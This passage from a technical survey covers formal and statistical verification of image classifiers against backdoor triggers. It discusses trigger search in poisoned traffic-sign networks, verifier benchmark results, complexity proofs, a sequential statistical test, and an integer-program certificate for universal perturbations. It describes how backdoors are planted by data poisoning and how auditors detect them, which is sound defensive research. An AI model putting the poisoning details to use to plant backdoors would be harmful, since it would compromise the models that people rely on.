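The traffic-sign experiment was harder. Sun's group poisoned two convolutional networks with a Firefox logo in the top left of each image, using "turn right" as the target label. VPN searched the smaller network, which had six convolutional layers and about 140,000 parameters. Marabou couldn't handle it, and nnenum needed 5,108 seconds (about 85 minutes) to return one trigger. That trigger sent just over 30% of test images to the target label, one of 43, while the planted logo had worked on every test image. If the search had required success on at least 14 of 16 random images,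 a trigger with a 30% success rate would have passed about three times in a million.

On the larger traffic-sign network, with about 494,000 parameters, the same trigger worked on 60% of images. Sun and colleagues see this kind of transfer as a way to audit networks that are too large for verifiers. The auditor trains a smaller network on the same data, searches it for a trigger, and tests that trigger on the original network, since both networks should learn any backdoor in the data.

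A trigger that passes such a test is as good as one found directly. But a proof that the smaller network is safe doesn't carry over to the larger one without a further argument linking the two. Sun and colleagues suggest that theories of how attacks transfer might supply a condition under which it would, but they don't derive one. The approach also works best when the auditor has the training data. Sun and colleagues write that the data aren't strictly necessary, without explaining how to do without them.

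### How large a network can complete verifiers handle?

The competition that α,β-CROWN won is the best guide to what complete verifiers can do. Its organisers run all the programs on rented machines of equal cost and give each task a time limit. A program gets points for proving a property or producing a counterexample. The table lists some of the 2026 tasks, with the largest share of each that any one program decided.

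| Network | Parameters | Average time limit | Best share decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 min | 100% |
| Fully connected, seven layers of 250 neurons | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 84% |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 80% |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 100 s | 89% |
| VGG16 for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 min | 100% |

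The VGG16 network has almost a thousand times as many parameters as the traffic-sign network that took VPN 85 minutes. Its 18 tasks allowed changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A 3×3 trigger resembles the easier tasks in its number of unknown pixels. The percentages for the ResNets would be higher on randomly selected images, because their tasks exclude the images that a fast relaxation could verify.

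Factors other than size can also make a task hard. Another set had 60 tasks, chosen for their difficulty, on convolutional networks trained to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN had already failed on 18 of them within 1,000 seconds. The best result was 38 of the 60, or 63%.

None of the image-classification tasks in the table involves finding one change that works on many images. The closest tasks are two new sets of 50, which exist only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format and use ACAS Xu networks. Judging by their names, one tests monotonicity by comparing outputs at different inputs, and the other compares different networks. α,β-CROWN decided all 100. But ACAS Xu networks have only 300 neurons and five inputs, and comparing two runs is a much smaller problem than solving a system with a hundred copies.

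A one-image verifier could already prove some networks safe, because a trigger is ruled out if even one image keeps its label under every possible block. With a limit of 100 seconds for each of the 676 positions of a 3×3 block, checking one image would take less than 19 hours. A second image from a different class would let the verifier also check the first image's own label as a target.

The competition also provides evidence on how far to trust verifiers described as sound. On the regular tasks, Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN that were incorrect or came without a valid counterexample. The α,β-CROWN result was on a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, designed to catch verifiers that report false proofs. Vibecheck came second overall and had no such results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it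 in two months with an AI coding assistant.

When a counterexample contradicts another program's proof, the organisers now run the network on it in a fixed software environment. They accept it as a refutation only if it satisfies every constraint with no tolerance. Otherwise, a trigger that succeeds by a tiny margin on one computer can fail on another. There is no such test for proofs yet, but the organisers' longer-term goals include requiring programs to produce proofs that a separate checker can confirm.

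### NP for a list of images

For a finite list of images, deciding whether a trigger exists is in NP. The values of the binary variables in the MILP encoding can serve as a certificate, because a single linear program can find the trigger once those values are fixed.

Wurm derives results of this kind from a 1985 theorem by Sontag about sentences that contain only addition, comparison and quantifiers. A ReLU network with constant weights can be written as such a formula, with length proportional to the network's size. The difficulty of a question then depends on how its quantifiers alternate. "There is a trigger that works on these hundred images" has a single block of "there is" quantifiers, because one can list the hundred conditions one by one.

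A complete solver can give a definite answer for a finite list in one call, although that call involves a hundred copies of the network. The solver's running time may still grow exponentially, since nobody knows a fast method for all problems in NP.

### One level higher for a whole region

Wurm's main result on triggers, in a September 2026 preprint, concerns a stronger requirement. The trigger must work on every input in a region defined by linear inequalities, and each trigger pixel takes a value from a finite list. The question is now whether there is a trigger such that the network gives the target label for every input in the region, and these infinitely many inputs can't be listed one by one. Wurm proves that this question is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the class of questions of the form "is there an $X$ such that for all $Y$ ...", where the rest is quick to check. "Complete" means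 that the trigger question is among the hardest questions in this class.

The proof translates a known problem of this class into a trigger problem. The known problem concerns a logical formula $\varphi$, a list of $m$ clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or", and the variables are split into two groups, $u$ and $v$. The problem is to decide whether some choice of $u$ makes $\varphi$ false for every choice of $v$.

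Wurm builds a ReLU network with one input for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For an input $z$ it computes two numbers between 0 and 1,

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) \quad\text{and}\quad 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z),$$

which represent the variable and its negation. For each clause, the network adds the relevant numbers and cuts the sum off at 1. The total over all clauses, $M$, is then the number of clauses that hold. Fractional inputs don't help to raise it, because $M$ is never higher than it would be after rounding every input to 0 or 1.

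The trigger block covers the inputs for $u$, and each of its pixels may be 0 or 1. The target label has the constant score $m-\tfrac12$, and the only other label has the score $M$. The target label wins if at least one clause fails. A trigger therefore works on every input exactly when the values it gives $u$ make it impossible to satisfy all the clauses.

For example, suppose the formula has two clauses, "$u$ or $v$" and "$u$ or not $v$", and the target's score is 1.5. If the trigger is 0, only one clause can hold at a time, so $M$ never exceeds 1 and the target wins on every input. If the trigger is 1, both clauses hold, so $M$ is 2 and the target loses. The trigger 0 therefore works, just as setting $u=\text{false}$ makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

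### What this implies for repeated robustness checks

A local robustness verifier can check one proposed trigger against the whole region, because that check involves a single "for every". If polynomially many such checks could always settle the trigger question, $\Sigma_2^p$ and every level of the polynomial hierarchy above it would collapse into a smaller class. Wurm's limit on robustness checks assumes the widely held conjecture that this collapse doesn't happen.

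In one exact search procedure, the verifier finds a trigger that works on a short list of inputs, which is an NP problem, and then checks it against the whole region. If the check finds an input on which the trigger fails, the verifier adds that input to the list and repeats the search. With finitely many pixel values, the loop always ends because each round eliminates at least one trigger. But by Wurm's theorem, the number of rounds can't always be polynomial unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

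The theorem rules out an efficient method that works for triggers of every size, but it doesn't prove that triggers of one small fixed shape, such as 3×3, are hard to find. In the proof, the trigger grows with the formula. A 3×3 block with 256 levels per pixel has $5\times10^{21}$ possible triggers however large the network is, and complexity theory treats a fixed number of checks as a constant. The theorem is also about the worst case, and many actual networks may be easy to verify.

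An auditor cares mainly about how the network behaves on realistic images, such as photographs. But a region defined by linear inequalities, such as all combinations of pixel values between 0 and 1, consists almost entirely of images that look like noise. A backdoor that works on nearly all photographs may fail on some of these noise-like images.

### Triggers with real-valued pixels

Wurm shows that the question stays within $\Sigma_2^p$ if the trigger pixels can take any real value, but leaves open whether it is still as hard. His hardness proof no longer works because an attacker can set a trigger pixel to $\tfrac12$, which makes the numbers for the variable and its negation both 0. A clause can then fail even if it would hold whether the variable were true or false.

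A penalty for fractional values appears to close the gap. Let $d(t)$ be the distance from a trigger pixel $t$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and change the score of the other label from $M$ to

$$M + 2m\sum_j d(t_j),$$

where the sum runs over the trigger pixels. A few ReLU neurons can compute each distance. For triggers made of zeros and ones, nothing changes.

Now take a trigger with fractional values, and round each to the nearer of 0 and 1. Suppose some $v$ satisfies all $m$ clauses with the rounded values. With that $v$ and the original fractional values, each clause contributes at least $1 - 2\sum_j d(t_j)$, so $M$ is at least $m - 2m\sum_j d(t_j)$. The penalty makes up the difference, so the other label scores at least $m$ and beats the target, which scores $m-\tfrac12$. A fractional trigger can therefore work only if the rounded one does too.

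The competition includes a set of tasks that use the same idea, encoding logical formulas as networks with a second output that detects inputs other than 0 and 1. If the argument is right, the real-valued trigger question is also complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, so allowing real values doesn't make the worst case easier.

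## How can a check on small groups of images cover a whole population?

Most planted triggers fail on a few images, so proving that no trigger flips every image in one fixed set doesn't rule them out. An auditor would rather know that no trigger works on, say, 90% of realistic images. To show this, Pham and Sun use verifyX, which searches for one trigger that flips every image in a set. They run it on many small random groups of images and count how often it returns SAFE.

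### From a group to a success rate

Suppose some trigger has a success rate of $\theta$ on a large population of images. It flips a randomly drawn image with probability $\theta$, and it flips all of $K$ independently drawn images with probability $\theta^K$. Other triggers may flip groups that this one misses, so the probability that at least one trigger flips the whole group is $\theta^K$ or more. VerifyX is sound and never returns SAFE for such a group. So if any trigger has a success rate of at least $\theta$,

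$$P(\text{verifyX returns SAFE for a random group}) \;\le\; 1-\theta^K.$$

If a trigger of the given shape has a success rate of 0.9, it works on every image in a fraction $\theta^K = 0.9^5 \approx 0.590$ of groups of five, so verifyX can return SAFE for at most 41% of groups. If verifyX returns SAFE for more than 41%, no trigger of that shape reaches a 90% success rate.

This argument relies only on verifyX being sound. False alarms and timeouts reduce the share of SAFE verdicts, which can prevent a conclusion but can't make it wrong. At these settings, verifyX needs to prove only slightly more than 41% of the groups safe to clear a network.

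Pham and Sun draw their groups from the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set. The images in a group are all different, so the draws aren't quite independent, but this changes the probability by less than 0.0001. Pham and Sun don't say whether they remove misclassified images, and images that already have the target label, before or after forming a group. Either order is sound, because a group that shrinks to four images is easier to flip, which only makes SAFE verdicts rarer.

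### The sequential test

The verifier can't check every possible group, so it has to judge the share of SAFE verdicts from a sample. Pham and Sun use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes as the traditional choice in statistical model checking, where a program simulates a random system to test claims about it. The test has no fixed sample size. After each group, it weighs two possible values for the share of SAFE verdicts against each other, one slightly above the threshold and one slightly below:

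$$p_0 = 1-\theta^K+\delta, \qquad p_1 = 1-\theta^K-\delta.$$

The gap between them is the *indifference region*, and $\delta$ is half its width. If $z$ of the first $n$ groups were SAFE, the likelihood ratio is

$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}.$$

This is the probability of these results if the true share is $p_1$, divided by their probability if it is $p_0$. Each SAFE verdict makes $R$ smaller, and every other verdict makes it larger. The whole procedure, *verifyPr*, repeats three steps:

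1. It draws $K$ random images and runs verifyX on them.
2. If verifyX returns UNSAFE, verifyPr tries the trigger on the whole test set. If the success rate is at least $\theta$, it stops and returns UNSAFE with the trigger.
3. It updates $R$. If $R \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, it returns SAFE. If $R \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$, it returns UNKNOWN. Otherwise it draws another group.

The user chooses two error rates, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The intended limit on the probability of returning UNKNOWN is $\alpha$ when the true share is $p_0$ or higher, and the intended limit on the probability of returning SAFE is $\beta$ when the true share is $p_1$ or lower. A low share of SAFE verdicts could come from false alarms instead of a backdoor, so verifyPr returns UNSAFE only when it has a concrete trigger.

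The two limits on $R$ are Wald's approximations, used because exact limits take a lot of work to compute. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, explain that with these limits one of the two error rates can be slightly higher than intended, but their sum can't exceed the intended sum. In an example with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the error rates are guaranteed to be at most 0.222 and 0.125, and in 10,000 simulated tests they were 0.175 and 0.082. The test ends with probability 1, but the number of rounds can't be known in advance.

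### Five images at a time

Pham and Sun work through a case with $K=5$, $\theta=0.9$ and $\alpha=\beta=\delta=0.01$. The threshold share is 0.410 (more exactly 0.4095), so $p_0 = 0.4195$ and $p_1=0.3995$. VerifyPr returns SAFE once $R$ falls to 1/99 and UNKNOWN once it rises to 99. Each SAFE verdict multiplies $R$ by

$$\frac{0.3995}{0.4195} \approx 0.952,$$

and any other verdict multiplies it by $0.6005/0.5805 \approx 1.034$. After 94 SAFE verdicts in a row, $R$ is still just above 1/99, and the 95th takes it below.

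For target label 0 on their example digit classifier, Pham and Sun report exactly 95 rounds. Four other labels took longer: 98 rounds for label 8, 100 for label 3, 117 for label 5 and 188 for label 2. Only one number of failures fits each total, so we can work out how many groups verifyX failed to prove safe: 2 for label 8, 3 for label 3, 13 for label 5 and 55 for label 2. The final verdict for label 2 was still SAFE, even though verifyX failed on 29% of the groups.

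Failures delay the verdict, and the delay grows as the share of SAFE groups approaches the threshold. If verifyX proves 90% of groups safe, the test takes about 113 rounds on average. At 50%, it takes about 610. At 41%, $R$ moves up and down without a trend, and the test takes about 13,000 rounds.

### Triggers close to the threshold

Neither error rate applies inside the indifference region, and a trigger with a success rate of exactly 90% can fall in the middle of it. If verifyX returned SAFE for every group that this trigger doesn't flip, and the search never found the trigger, verifyPr would return SAFE about half the time.

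Pham and Sun state their guarantee for all success rates of at least $\theta$, but the limit of about 1% on false SAFE verdicts begins a little higher, at

$$(\theta^K+\delta)^{1/K} = 0.6005^{1/5} \approx 0.903.$$

For $K=10$ and $\theta=0.8$, the limit on the probability of error applies only from a success rate of 0.807. Starting the indifference region at the threshold, with $p_1 = 1-\theta^K$ and $p_0 = 1-\theta^K+2\delta$, extends the limit to every trigger with a success rate of $\theta$ or more. In the worked case, this raises the minimum number of rounds only from 95 to 97. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (2006) presents a different remedy, a test that sometimes returns "undecided" so that it can limit the probability of error in all cases.

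### How large should a group be?

With $K=1$, verifyX looks for a trigger that flips a single image and will usually find one. The test can succeed only if more than 10% of images (for $\theta=0.9$) resist every trigger of the given shape at every position. Large groups are much harder to flip, but each takes longer to check if the verifier must go through all the images. The threshold also approaches 1 as $K$ grows, so the test needs more rounds and allows fewer failures. Pham and Sun chose $K=5$ and $K=10$ after preliminary experiments and leave a theory of the best $K$ to future work.

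With $\alpha=\beta=\delta=0.01$, the formulas give these values for their four settings:

| Group size $K$ | Success rate $\theta$ | Share of groups to prove safe | Fewest rounds for SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.410 | 95 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.651 | 150 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.672 | 155 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.893 | 206 |

The choice of $\delta$ also limits the group size, because $p_0$ has to stay below 1. With $\delta=0.01$, a group can have at most 43 images for $\theta=0.9$ and at most 20 for $\theta=0.8$.

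Even with an exact verifier, which never raises a false alarm, groups can also be too small for the test to return SAFE. Suppose a large population consists in equal parts of images that behave like A, B and C from the three-image example. For any two of these kinds there is a trigger that works on both, but no trigger works on all three. The best success rate is therefore two thirds, so the network has no trigger with a success rate of 80%. An exact verifier returns SAFE for a group only if it contains all three kinds. Of groups of five, 61.7% do, which is below the required 67.2%, so the test would probably return UNKNOWN. Of groups of ten, 94.8% do, which is above the required 89.3%, so the test would return SAFE.

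Small groups fail here because three different triggers each flip some of them. Together, the triggers flip about $3 \times (2/3)^K$ of all groups. This fraction is larger than $0.8^K$ for $K=5$ but falls faster as $K$ grows. A network with many weak triggers therefore needs larger groups than one with only a few.

### The 240 tasks

Pham and Sun tested verifyPr on six clean MNIST networks, two for each of the activation functions ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. One network in each pair had three hidden layers of 10 neurons, and the other had five hidden layers of 50. Testing each network with four settings and ten target labels made 240 tasks. The time limit per task was two hours for the smaller networks and ten hours for the larger ones. The trigger shape was again 3×3.

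With the best setting, $K=5$ and $\theta=0.9$, both ReLU networks and the smaller sigmoid network were SAFE for all ten labels, and the larger sigmoid network for nine. The table gives the average time per label in minutes for each combination of group size and success rate.

| Clean network | Groups of 5, 90% success | Groups of 10, 90% success | Groups of 5, 80% success | Groups of 10, 80% success |
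|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 | 32 | 47 | 56 | 69 |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | 342 | 494 | 552 | 600 |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 | 47 | 59 | 93 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 | 477 | 588 | 600 | 600 |
| Tanh, 3 layers of 10 | 114 | 105 | 51 | 26 |
| Tanh, 5 layers of 50 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

An average of 600 minutes means that the tasks for all ten labels reached the time limit. This happened in seven of the 24 cells, so at least 70 of the 240 tasks ended without a decision.

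If Pham and Sun kept $\alpha=\beta=\delta=0.01$, the minimum numbers of rounds explain most of the pattern for ReLU. For the smaller network, dividing the time for each setting by its minimum number of rounds gives about 20 seconds per round in all four settings. For the larger network, the first three settings give 3.3 to 3.6 minutes per round. At that speed, the minimum of 206 rounds in the last setting would take more than 11 hours, so no label could have finished within ten hours.

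Checking a group of ten images took hardly longer than checking five, probably because verifyX rules out a trigger position as soon as it finds one image that no trigger there can flip. Larger groups increased the total time mainly because the test needed more rounds.

The same explanation fits the larger sigmoid network if a round took about four minutes. The ten-hour limit then allowed about 150 rounds. That is just enough for $K=10$ and $\theta=0.9$, where at least one label finished, since the average time of 588 minutes is under the limit. It is too few for the two settings with $\theta=0.8$, where no label finished.

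The smaller sigmoid network was the exception. At $\theta=0.8$, more of its labels were SAFE with groups of ten than with groups of five, although the larger groups need more rounds. Pham and Sun think verifyX raised many false alarms on groups of five, which made the test go back and forth until time ran out.

The thresholds support this. Changing $\theta$ changes how often verifyX must return SAFE for a group of five, but not how often it does. All ten labels passed when the required share was 41%, but some of their actual shares must have been near or below 67%, the share required for $\theta=0.8$. In the worked case, verifyX returned SAFE for 71% of label 2's groups. If that share held, it would be so close to 67% that the test for $\theta=0.8$ would take about 1,400 rounds. At 20 seconds per round, the two-hour limit allows only 360.

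On the smaller tanh network, the times instead fell from 114 minutes to 26, partly because verification ended early for labels 2 and 5 at $\theta=0.8$, when verifyPr found triggers that worked on at least 80% of images. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal perturbations, since nobody had planted a backdoor. UNKNOWN verdicts probably also came sooner. If verifyX never returns SAFE, the test stops after 136 rounds in the first setting, 81 in the second, 76 in the third and 25 in the last.

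### Most of these rounds were unnecessary

The worked case needs far fewer than 95 rounds. If a trigger with a 90% success rate exists, verifyX returns SAFE for a random group with probability at most 0.41, so the probability of six SAFE verdicts in a row is at most $0.41^6$, or about 0.5%. An auditor who decides in advance to test six groups and accept the network only if all six are SAFE would have a lower risk of clearing a backdoored network than with the sequential test.

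The sequential test takes long because $\delta$ is small. It has to distinguish a 0.3995 share of SAFE groups from a 0.4195 share, and a SAFE verdict is almost equally likely under both. But a verifier that works well on a clean network returns SAFE for most groups, and a share of 80% or 90% is easy to distinguish from 41%.

Legay and Delahaye note that a sequential test is usually faster than a fixed sample for the same two shares and error rates, so it makes sense to keep the test and widen the region upwards. With $p_1=0.41$ and $p_0=0.70$, nine SAFE verdicts in a row are enough, and label 2 would need about 25 rounds on average instead of the 188 it took. The limit on false SAFE verdicts stays at about 1%. But if the verifier's share of SAFE groups is between 41% and 70%, the test may return UNKNOWN for a clean network, whereas with the narrow region it would eventually return SAFE.

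Many of the timeouts in the experiment may therefore be due more to the choice of $\delta$ than to any weakness in verifyX. For the larger ReLU network with $K=10$ and $\theta=0.8$, 41 groups would have been enough if all were SAFE, and checking them would have taken about two and a half hours.

### What the final SAFE means

A SAFE verdict from verifyPr, unlike one from verifyX, is a statistical claim about the population the groups came from. It applies to one trigger shape and one target label. In the worked case, if a trigger with a success rate of at least 90.3% existed, the procedure would have at most about a 1% chance of returning SAFE.

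The probability that a cleared network is clean also depends on how common backdoors are, so it isn't necessarily 99%. Someone who ran the procedure on 1,000 networks with such a backdoor would expect to clear at most about ten of them. Testing all ten labels doesn't increase this risk for a single network, because clearing a backdoored network completely requires a SAFE result for the attacker's target label, and the probability of that is still at most about 1%.

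For Pham and Sun, the population is the MNIST test set, so their verdicts don't directly cover other handwritten digits. But the argument also works for an infinite population. If an auditor took a new photograph for each of the 475 images in the worked case's 95 groups, the resulting claim would cover everything that camera photographs under the same conditions. Zeng and colleagues also generalize from a sample to a population, but they bound the share of images that a perturbation can flip instead of counting SAFE verdicts.

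## How can integer variables bound the share of images a trigger flips?

A SAFE verdict from verifyX means that no trigger flips every image in a set, but the best trigger could still flip all but one. Zeng and colleagues instead compute a share of the images that the network is certain to classify correctly when the attacker makes the same change to all of them, whatever that change is. They use a mixed-integer program whose integer variables keep track of images and labels, whereas the exact encoding needs an integer variable for every unstable neuron.

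The attacker adds the same perturbation $\delta$ to every image and may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The method needs only a small change to handle a trigger that overwrites a block of pixels instead.

### Linear bounds that share one unknown

Take an image $i$ with correct label $y_i$. Its *margin* over a wrong label $j$ is the score of $y_i$ minus the score of $j$, and the network classifies the image correctly if all its margins are positive. Back-substitution, as in DeepPoly, gives a linear lower bound on each margin:

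$$\text{margin}_{ij}(\delta) \;\ge\; a_{ij}\cdot\delta + b_{ij}.$$

Zeng and colleagues keep the right-hand side as a linear expression in $\delta$. Their software, auto_LiRPA, treats each image as a constant and $\delta$ as the only unknown, so the bounds of all the images are functions of the same variables. A tool for local robustness would instead give each image its own worst perturbation by replacing the right-hand side with its smallest value, $b_{ij} - \epsilon\lVert a_{ij}\rVert_1$. Here $\lVert a_{ij}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

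An image is *certified* at a particular $\delta$ if all its lower bounds at that $\delta$ are positive. The remaining task is to find the $\delta$ that leaves the fewest images certified. The network classifies at least that many images correctly under any permitted perturbation.

### The integer program

Zeng and colleagues use two families of binary variables. The variable $q_i$ is 1 if image $i$ is certified. The variable $h_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the hardest wrong label for image $i$, meaning the one with the smallest lower bound. For $n$ images the program is

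$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \frac1n\sum_i q_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & -\tau(1-q_i) \;\le\; \sum_{j\ne y_i} h_{ij}\,(a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}) \;\le\; \tau q_i,\\
& \sum_{j\ne y_i} h_{ij} = 1,\\
& h_{ij}\,(a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}) - \tau(1-h_{ij}) \;\le\; a_{ik}\cdot\delta+b_{ik} \quad\text{for all wrong labels } j,k,\\
& -\epsilon \le \delta_p \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every pixel } p.
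\end{aligned}$$

The last two lines about $h$ select exactly one label per image, the hardest one, so the sum in the first constraint is that label's lower bound. $q_i$ must be 1 if this bound is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the bound is zero, $q_i$ can take either value, and the minimisation sets it to 0.

The constant $\tau$ must be at least the sum of the absolute values of each image's lower bounds, for every permitted $\delta$. If it is too small, the constraints exclude some perturbations, and the program may certify too many images. If it is much larger than necessary, the answer is still correct, but fractional values of the binaries are harder for the solver to rule out.

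As written, the program multiplies $h_{ij}$ by the unknown $\delta$, so it isn't strictly linear. One extra continuous variable per image, equal to the smallest lower bound, removes these products without adding binary variables.

With $n$ images and $K$ labels, there are $n$ binary variables $q_i$ and $n(K-1)$ binary variables $h_{ij}$, or $nK$ in total. A hundred images and ten labels need 1,000 binary variables, however large the network is. The smallest MNIST network in the experiments has 900 neurons in its second and third layers, so an exact encoding of a hundred copies, one per image, could need up to 90,000 binary variables for those two layers alone. The size of the network still affects how long the linear bounds take to compute.

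The solver's problem is also much smaller than in verifyX, because no neuron variables remain. This can make the result somewhat less precise, because the bounds for two labels of the same image may rely on different values for the same neuron, which verifyX's constraints would not allow.

### The three images

In the three-image example, suppose "other" is the correct label for A, B and C. Its score is 0.3, so the margin is 0.3 minus the target score, and the lower bounds are

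$$\text{A: } -0.2, \qquad \text{B: } 0.3-t, \qquad \text{C: } t-0.7.$$

The bounds for B and C are exact, while the bound for A comes from DeepPoly's upper limit of 0.5 on the target score. At $t=0.5$ all three lower bounds are $-0.2$, so the program sets every $q_i$ to 0 and certifies 0 of the 3 images, although the true worst-case accuracy is one third.

This is the same false alarm as before, and splitting the range of $t$ again removes it. For $t\le0.5$, A's exact margin is $t-0.2$, and for every $t$ in that half, A or B remains certified. For every $t$ in the upper half, A or C remains certified. The smaller of the two halves' minima is 1 of 3, which is correct.

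If the other label scores 0.6 instead, the lower bounds are 0.1, $0.6-t$ and $t-0.4$. A tool that treats the images separately certifies only A, because B fails at $t=1$ and C at $t=0$. The integer program certifies two of the three, because no single value of $t$ makes both B and C fail.

### From a batch to the whole population

So far the result covers only the images in the batch. Zeng and colleagues extend it to the population from which the images came, with a short proof that doesn't need the sequential test. They use three quantities for a perturbation $\delta$:

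- $U(\delta)$ is the share of the population that the network classifies correctly under $\delta$;
- $V(\delta)$ is the share of the population that the linear bounds certify at $\delta$;
- $\hat V(\delta)$ is the share of the $n$ sampled images that the bounds certify at $\delta$.

The integer program computes the minimum of $\hat V$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the random choice of images,

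$$U(\delta) \;\ge\; \min_{\delta'}\hat V(\delta') - \gamma \qquad\text{for every permitted } \delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the solution of

$$(1+4\gamma)\ln(1+4\gamma) - 4\gamma = \frac4n\ln\frac1\xi.$$

For $\xi=0.1$, the allowance $\gamma$ is about 0.115 with 100 images and 0.035 with 1,000.

One sample can cover infinitely many perturbations. This may seem surprising, because testing many candidates on a sample and picking the one with the best score usually requires a correction, since part of that score is luck. A common correction, the union bound, adds up the probabilities of error over all the candidates.

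The proof avoids this by looking at only one perturbation, the one that is truly worst for the whole population. Call it $\delta^*$. Nobody knows what it is, but it depends only on the network and the population, so it is the same whichever images end up in the sample. For this fixed perturbation, $\hat V(\delta^*)$ is an ordinary average of $n$ independent zeros and ones with mean $V(\delta^*)$. Bennett's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average can stray from its mean, shows that it exceeds the mean by more than $\gamma$ with probability at most $\xi$. The rest is a chain of inequalities:

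$$U(\delta) \;\ge\; U(\delta^*) \;\ge\; V(\delta^*) \;\ge\; \hat V(\delta^*)-\gamma \;\ge\; \min_{\delta'}\hat V(\delta')-\gamma.$$

The first step holds because $\delta^*$ is the worst perturbation, and the second because the network correctly classifies every certified image. Only the third step involves chance. The last holds because the minimum score over perturbations is never above the score of any one perturbation. The solver may well find a perturbation that is unusually damaging on this sample, but that only makes the certificate more conservative.

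The last step requires the true minimum. If the solver runs out of time, the best perturbation it has found may not reach that minimum. MILP solvers also report a lower bound on the minimum, which is safe to use instead.

A sharper version of the theorem adds $U(\delta^*)-V(\delta^*)$ to the right-hand side. This term is the share of the population that resists the worst perturbation but that the linear bounds can't prove resists it. It can't be computed in practice, but it shows how much the result could improve with tighter bounds.

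In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 MNIST images, $\epsilon=6/255$ and $\xi=0.1$. They concluded, with at least 90% confidence, that no permitted perturbation reduces the network's accuracy on the population below 84.73%. Adding back the allowance $\gamma$ gives a certified share of 88.2% in the sample. This allowance is larger than necessary. Within the same proof, the simpler Hoeffding's inequality would give a population bound of 84.8%, and an exact binomial calculation would give about 86.8%.

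Larger samples also help because the solver can tailor a perturbation to a few images more easily than to many. The certified share therefore tends to rise with the sample size, as it did in this experiment, while the allowance shrinks.

### How much the shared bound gains

Zeng and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on MNIST and two small residual networks, ResNet-2B and ResNet-4B, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each setting, they drew 100 random images and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives the percentage of images certified in some of these settings. "Adversarial" training means the network learned from images with small harmful changes.

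| Network and training | Largest change per pixel | Each image separately | One shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-small, ordinary | 4/255 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Conv-small, ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3 | 63.3 |
| Conv-4-layer, ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Conv-big, ordinary | 4/255 | 41.7 | 45.3 |
| Conv-big, ordinary | 8/255 | 0 | 0 |
| Conv-4-layer, adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
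| ResNet-2B, adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| ResNet-4B, adversarial | 3/255 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gain is 12.7 percentage points. Gains are small when the perturbation is so slight that most images pass individually, and they disappear when the bounds are so loose that the solver can make every image fail at once.

A low certified share doesn't mean that a harmful perturbation exists. In a comparison of defences at $\epsilon=16/255$, Zeng and colleagues certified only 0.33% of images for a network with ordinary training, yet the strongest of three attacks left its accuracy at 98.6%. The true worst accuracy could be anywhere in between. For a network trained with interval bounds, the gap was much smaller: they certified 95.7%, and the attacks left at least 98.6%. (They describe these networks as ResNet-4B on CIFAR-10. But the clean accuracy is about 99%, and the adversarially trained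 network has a certified share of 31% here, while the ResNet-4B in the table above has none at a much smaller $\epsilon$. The dataset label may be a mistake.)

### What it found in poisoned networks

Zeng and colleagues also applied the certificate to two kinds of backdoor in an MNIST network, each planted by poisoning 20% of the training data. The first trigger was a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than 5/255. Before $\epsilon$ reached 5/255, the certified share fell more sharply for the poisoned network than for the same network trained on clean data. The second trigger, a BadNets trigger, changed pixels by up to 255/255. The certified shares of the poisoned and clean networks then looked alike, because the bounds became useless long before $\epsilon$ was large enough to include the trigger.

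Even the first result is hard to use in an audit, because someone who has downloaded a network usually has no clean copy to compare it with, and because loose bounds can also cause a sharp drop.

To identify the target label of a backdoor with large changes, they use the certificate in a different way. The defender starts from a suspicious training set, not a finished network, and proceeds as follows:

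1. Train ten ResNet-4B networks on the set, from different random starting points, using adversarial training with changes of up to 16/255.
2. Feed 100 images of random noise to each network and compute the certified share for each label.
3. Average these shares over the ten networks and look for a label with an unusually high one.

Only the attacker's target label gets a high certified share, although one might expect its share to be low. Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training pushes a network towards features that reliably predict a label, so the network firmly learns the trigger, which is extremely reliable. The target label's share rose with the proportion of poisoned images. The method also worked on two other attacks, one using a smooth pattern and the other an almost invisible one.

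This is a statistical test for signs of a backdoor and gives no guarantee. A high share for one label doesn't prove that a trigger exists, and the method doesn't produce a trigger to test. It also needs the training data, which the certificate does not. All three attacks targeted label 0, so the experiments don't show whether the method works equally well for other labels.

### From small changes to an overwritten block

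*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that some backdoors, but by no means all, work like universal perturbations. It also warns that a certificate for small changes under one measure of size does not protect against attacks that are small under another. For example, a 3×3 trigger changes only nine pixels but may change each of them completely.

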